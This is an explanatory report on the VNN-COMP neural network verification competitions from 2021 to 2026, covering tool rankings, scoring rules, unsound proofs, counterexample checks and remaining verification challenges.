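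In the competition, Debona solved 59 instances on mnistfc to VeriNet's 60, and scored 89.1%. Both tools solved 49 instances on eran, but Debona's score of 56.0% there implies that the organisers judged two further answers wrong and deducted 200 points. Twelve more wrong answers on nn4sys reduced its score on that benchmark to zero. On acasxu, Debona solved only 126 instances to VeriNet's 185.

These results do not isolate the effect of the two kinds of bounds, because the 2021 version of VeriNet also included the DeepSplit improvements. Debona placed low overall partly because it had results on only four of the nine benchmarks. Brix and Noll note on its code page that it supported only fully connected layers.

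## What the organisers and outside researchers concluded about the field

### The organisers' conclusions in 2021

Bak and colleagues found significant progress in scale and speed on the two sets of problems carried over from 2020, ACAS Xu and the CIFAR-10 networks. They cautioned that better hardware could account for some of the speed-up, since each team had used its own machine in 2020.

The history of ACAS Xu suggests that much of the progress was real. When researchers first tried to verify these properties, some instances took days and others never finished. In 2021, four tools solved 185 of the 186 instances within 116 seconds each. Hardware alone is unlikely to explain such a large improvement, though the improvement took several years rather than one.

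Bak and colleagues also observed that GPU tools generally did better, as did tools that supported many benchmarks. The results can't separate these two effects, because all three GPU tools had results on at least eight of the nine benchmarks. Bak and colleagues suggested a follow-up study to find out why several tools gave conflicting answers.

These conclusions come from people with a stake in the results. The developers of all the tools, including the organisers' own nnenum, NNV and NV.jl, helped prepare and review the report. A family foundation also funded cash prizes. Still, none of the organisers' tools placed higher than eighth, and anyone can recalculate the scores from the published logs and scripts.

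### VeriNet's third place in 2022

In 2021 the organisers had to settle disagreements between tools by comparing their answers. Under the 2022 rules, described in *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (Müller, Brix et al., 2022), a tool that reported a violation had to supply a valid counterexample. The organisers counted its answer as correct if it did, and otherwise judged it wrong and deducted 100 points.

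A counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it. The rule does less to expose false proofs, which still go unnoticed unless another tool finds a counterexample.

VeriNet came third of eleven tools, behind alpha-beta-CROWN and MN-BaB, a new verifier from ETH Zurich. This time it ran on a machine with a GPU and 32 virtual processors. The organisers had added this option after several teams said in 2021 that their tools would run faster with both a strong CPU and a strong GPU.

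Debona came eighth. Its developers had changed it to try VeriNet's parallel bounds first and use their own separate bounds, which take more computation, only if the first ones failed.

### The review of the first three years

In their review of the 2020 to 2022 competitions, Brix and colleagues identify two trends among the leading tools, the move to GPUs and the use of branch and bound. Three of the top four tools used GPUs in 2021, as did all of the top three in 2022. The top two tools used branch and bound in 2021, and the top three did in 2022. GPUs suit branch and bound because branching produces many similar subproblems, and a GPU can compute bounds for them in parallel.

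The top two tools in 2022 also used tighter relaxations. MN-BaB added constraints that cover several neurons at once. Alpha-beta-CROWN added cutting planes, which are extra inequalities that exclude some of the spurious solutions a relaxation allows. VeriNet's 2021 method gave each ReLU its own pair of lines, independently of the other ReLUs in its layer.

Brix and four colleagues, who wrote the review, had all worked on tools in the competition, but they are open about its weaknesses. Because the overall score is a sum over benchmarks, it favours tools that support all of them. FastBATLLNN, a fast verifier for one special type of network, could enter only one of the twelve scored benchmarks in 2022. It could not have earned more than 100 of the 1,200 possible points, and it came ninth. Brix and colleagues think the scoring usefully encourages developers to support more kinds of problems,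 but worry that it discourages new teams. In 2022, 18 tools registered and only 11 took part.

Another weakness is that teams could tune their tools for each benchmark and, in practice, for each network. MN-BaB's developers, for instance, picked its methods by hand for each benchmark or type of network. Someone verifying a new network would have to find good settings without the developers' help, so competition results are closer to a tool's best performance than to what a typical user would get.

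Tuning also makes progress hard to measure, since running an old tool on new benchmarks puts it at a disadvantage. The organisers had kept the cifar2020 benchmark for year-to-year comparisons, but by 2022 few of its instances remained unsolved.

The competition also differs from ordinary use because it restarts the tool for every instance, whereas a user would often check many properties of the same network in one session. A tool is not penalised for spending the full time limit on an instance it cannot solve, but a user would benefit if it stopped early and moved on.

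### Can the proofs be trusted?

Brix and colleagues write that few or none of the tools were sound in floating-point arithmetic, so rounding errors could invalidate proofs from most of VeriNet's rivals as well as its own. The risk is greater for tools that use 32-bit numbers to save time. The number of affected proofs is unknown.

Ordinary bugs can also produce false proofs, and some benchmarks cannot reveal them. In 2021, no tool found a counterexample on any of the 72 instances of cifar10_resnet. A program that always answered "verified" would have received 720 points on them before time bonuses, more than alpha-beta-CROWN's winning total of 623. Brix and colleagues therefore suggest including some false properties in every benchmark and rewarding tools that produce a proof another program can check.

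### What remained difficult

The review lists four remaining challenges:

- **Small networks with little regularisation.** Regularisation is a training technique that discourages extreme behaviour. Without it, even a small network can require extremely precise bounds.
- **Medium-sized networks.** The cost of branch and bound grows exponentially with the number of successive splits a proof needs.
- **Large image networks.** When every pixel can change, the verifier has to keep track of a huge number of neurons, so memory becomes a problem.
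- **Tasks other than classification.** Researchers had done little work on verifying networks that outline or locate objects in images.

Developers can make verification easier by training a network with it in mind, but Brix and colleagues note that this severely reduces accuracy. Most competition benchmarks therefore used networks trained without regard to verification.

### A comparison by outside researchers

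In *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification*, König, Bosman and colleagues (2024) tested verifiers on local robustness problems from 79 networks. None of the researchers had entered a tool in the 2021 competition. They extended an earlier study of CPU-based verifiers, including VeriNet, to cover GPU-based ones. They took the point of view of a practitioner, who does not have each tool's developers available to adapt it to each benchmark.

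They found that no verifier was best on all problems and that leading verifiers often solved different instances. Neurify and VeriNet did so on CIFAR-10 networks, even though VeriNet builds on Neurify and had beaten it in Henriksen and Lomuscio's tests. Running both could therefore solve more instances than running either alone, a benefit that a ranking would not show.

Two measures describe how much a verifier adds to a group. Its marginal contribution is the number of instances the group would not solve without it. Its Shapley value is its average contribution over every order in which the verifiers could join the group one at a time.

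Suppose verifiers A and B solve the same ten instances, while C solves three others. A and B each have a marginal contribution of zero, because either can replace the other, while C's is three. A and B share the credit for their ten instances, so their Shapley values are five each, and C's is three. C would come last in a ranking by instances solved, but a user who already had A would gain three solved instances by adding C and none by adding B.

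VeriNet's second place in 2021 shows that it did well across many kinds of problems. The competition's overall score does not measure how many more instances a user of alpha-beta-CROWN would solve by also running VeriNet.

### The competition in 2025 and 2026

VeriNet did not enter in 2025 or 2026. Alpha-beta-CROWN won both years. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that it scored 1,566.9 out of a possible 1,600 in the 2025 main track, ahead of NeuralSAT from George Mason University and PyRAT from the French research institute CEA-List. They observed that the best tools seemed to be converging on branch and bound with linear bounds computed on GPUs. VeriNet already combined linear bounds with branch and bound in 2020.

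Eleven teams entered 13 tools in 2026. The main track had 24 benchmarks and 3,373 instances. The table shows the results for the top four tools, taken from *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

| Tool | Score (of 2,400) | Verified | Falsified | Penalties |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| alpha-beta-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
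| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |

Vibecheck was a new tool that Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak created in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming assistant. It combines several established methods, including optimised linear bounds and branch and bound on a GPU.

NeuralSAT received 86 of its 94 penalties on a benchmark of sentence classifiers, which reduced its score there to zero. Without those 86, it would have finished third, about one point ahead of PyRAT.

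On 22 of the 24 benchmarks, alpha-beta-CROWN solved at least as many instances as any other tool. Combining verifiers therefore offers less benefit than König and colleagues' results suggest, at least when experts have tuned the leading tool for each benchmark.

#### Progress on the remaining challenges

The clearest progress is on large networks. The biggest network in the 2026 competition, VGG-16, classifies photographs and has 138 million parameters. Its benchmark has 18 instances, which cover changes ranging from a single pixel to the whole image. Alpha-beta-CROWN verified all 18, and Vibecheck verified 16.

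However, a network's size is not a reliable measure of how hard it is to verify. Alpha-beta-CROWN solved only 123 of 200 instances on two small vision transformers, a type of image network, with fewer than 80,000 parameters each. This was partly because Alpha-beta-CROWN's developers, who proposed the benchmark, had removed the instances that a simple method could verify.

The results on medium-sized networks were also incomplete. Alpha-beta-CROWN solved 160 of 200 instances on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of photographs, and 177 of 200 on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes.

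The competition now includes more tasks other than classification. Alpha-beta-CROWN solved 66 of 72 instances on an object detector, though its developers had simplified the network to make verification easier. It also solved 68 of 69 instances on networks that predict how to run a power grid.

Training for robustness still lowers accuracy considerably. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University trained state-of-the-art robust networks for a 2026 benchmark. One of them classified 57% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and alpha-beta-CROWN could prove robustness for only 35% when each pixel could vary by 8/255 of its range. Across six such networks, alpha-beta-CROWN timed out after 1,000 seconds on about 5% of 60,000 properties.

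#### Which criticisms the organisers have addressed

The organisers have fixed several weaknesses of the 2021 competition. Tools must now support their counterexamples, and teams can choose a machine with both a strong CPU and a strong GPU. In 2025 the organisers dropped time bonuses, so errors in measuring start-up time no longer decide close results.

Checking counterexamples proved harder than expected. Kaulen and colleagues found that the same input could violate a property on one machine but not on another because of rounding. They published two sets of scores, one with exact checks and one that allowed an error of one millionth. The looser check raised the number of answers judged wrong for SobolBox, a sampling-based tool, from 55 to 437, and NNV and nnenum swapped places in the ranking.

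In 2026 the organisers required a counterexample's input to satisfy the stated limits exactly. If its output missed the condition for a violation by at most 0.0001, they still gave the tool full points but did not use the result to penalise tools that had verified the property. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this does not fully solve the problem, because the reference program used for checking also rounds numbers.

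False proofs remain difficult to detect. SobolBox estimates a network's output range by sampling and optimisation, and its developer says its "verified" answers are unsound. It still received full marks on two benchmarks in 2026. On the vision transformer benchmark, a tool called ACT reported all 200 instances as verified, while no other tool solved more than 123. ACT may have a better method for these networks, but the benchmark's developers had removed most instances with counterexamples, so a bug could also explain the result.

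Two newer benchmarks address this problem. One converts logic puzzles with known answers into networks, and the other contains hidden counterexamples that standard attacks are unlikely to find. Alpha-beta-CROWN received its only penalty on the second benchmark and lost first place there as a result.

The organisers still allow tuning for each benchmark and have no scored benchmark designed to track progress from year to year. They still list both as areas for possible improvement. In the longer term, they aim to require tools to produce proofs for the properties they verify.
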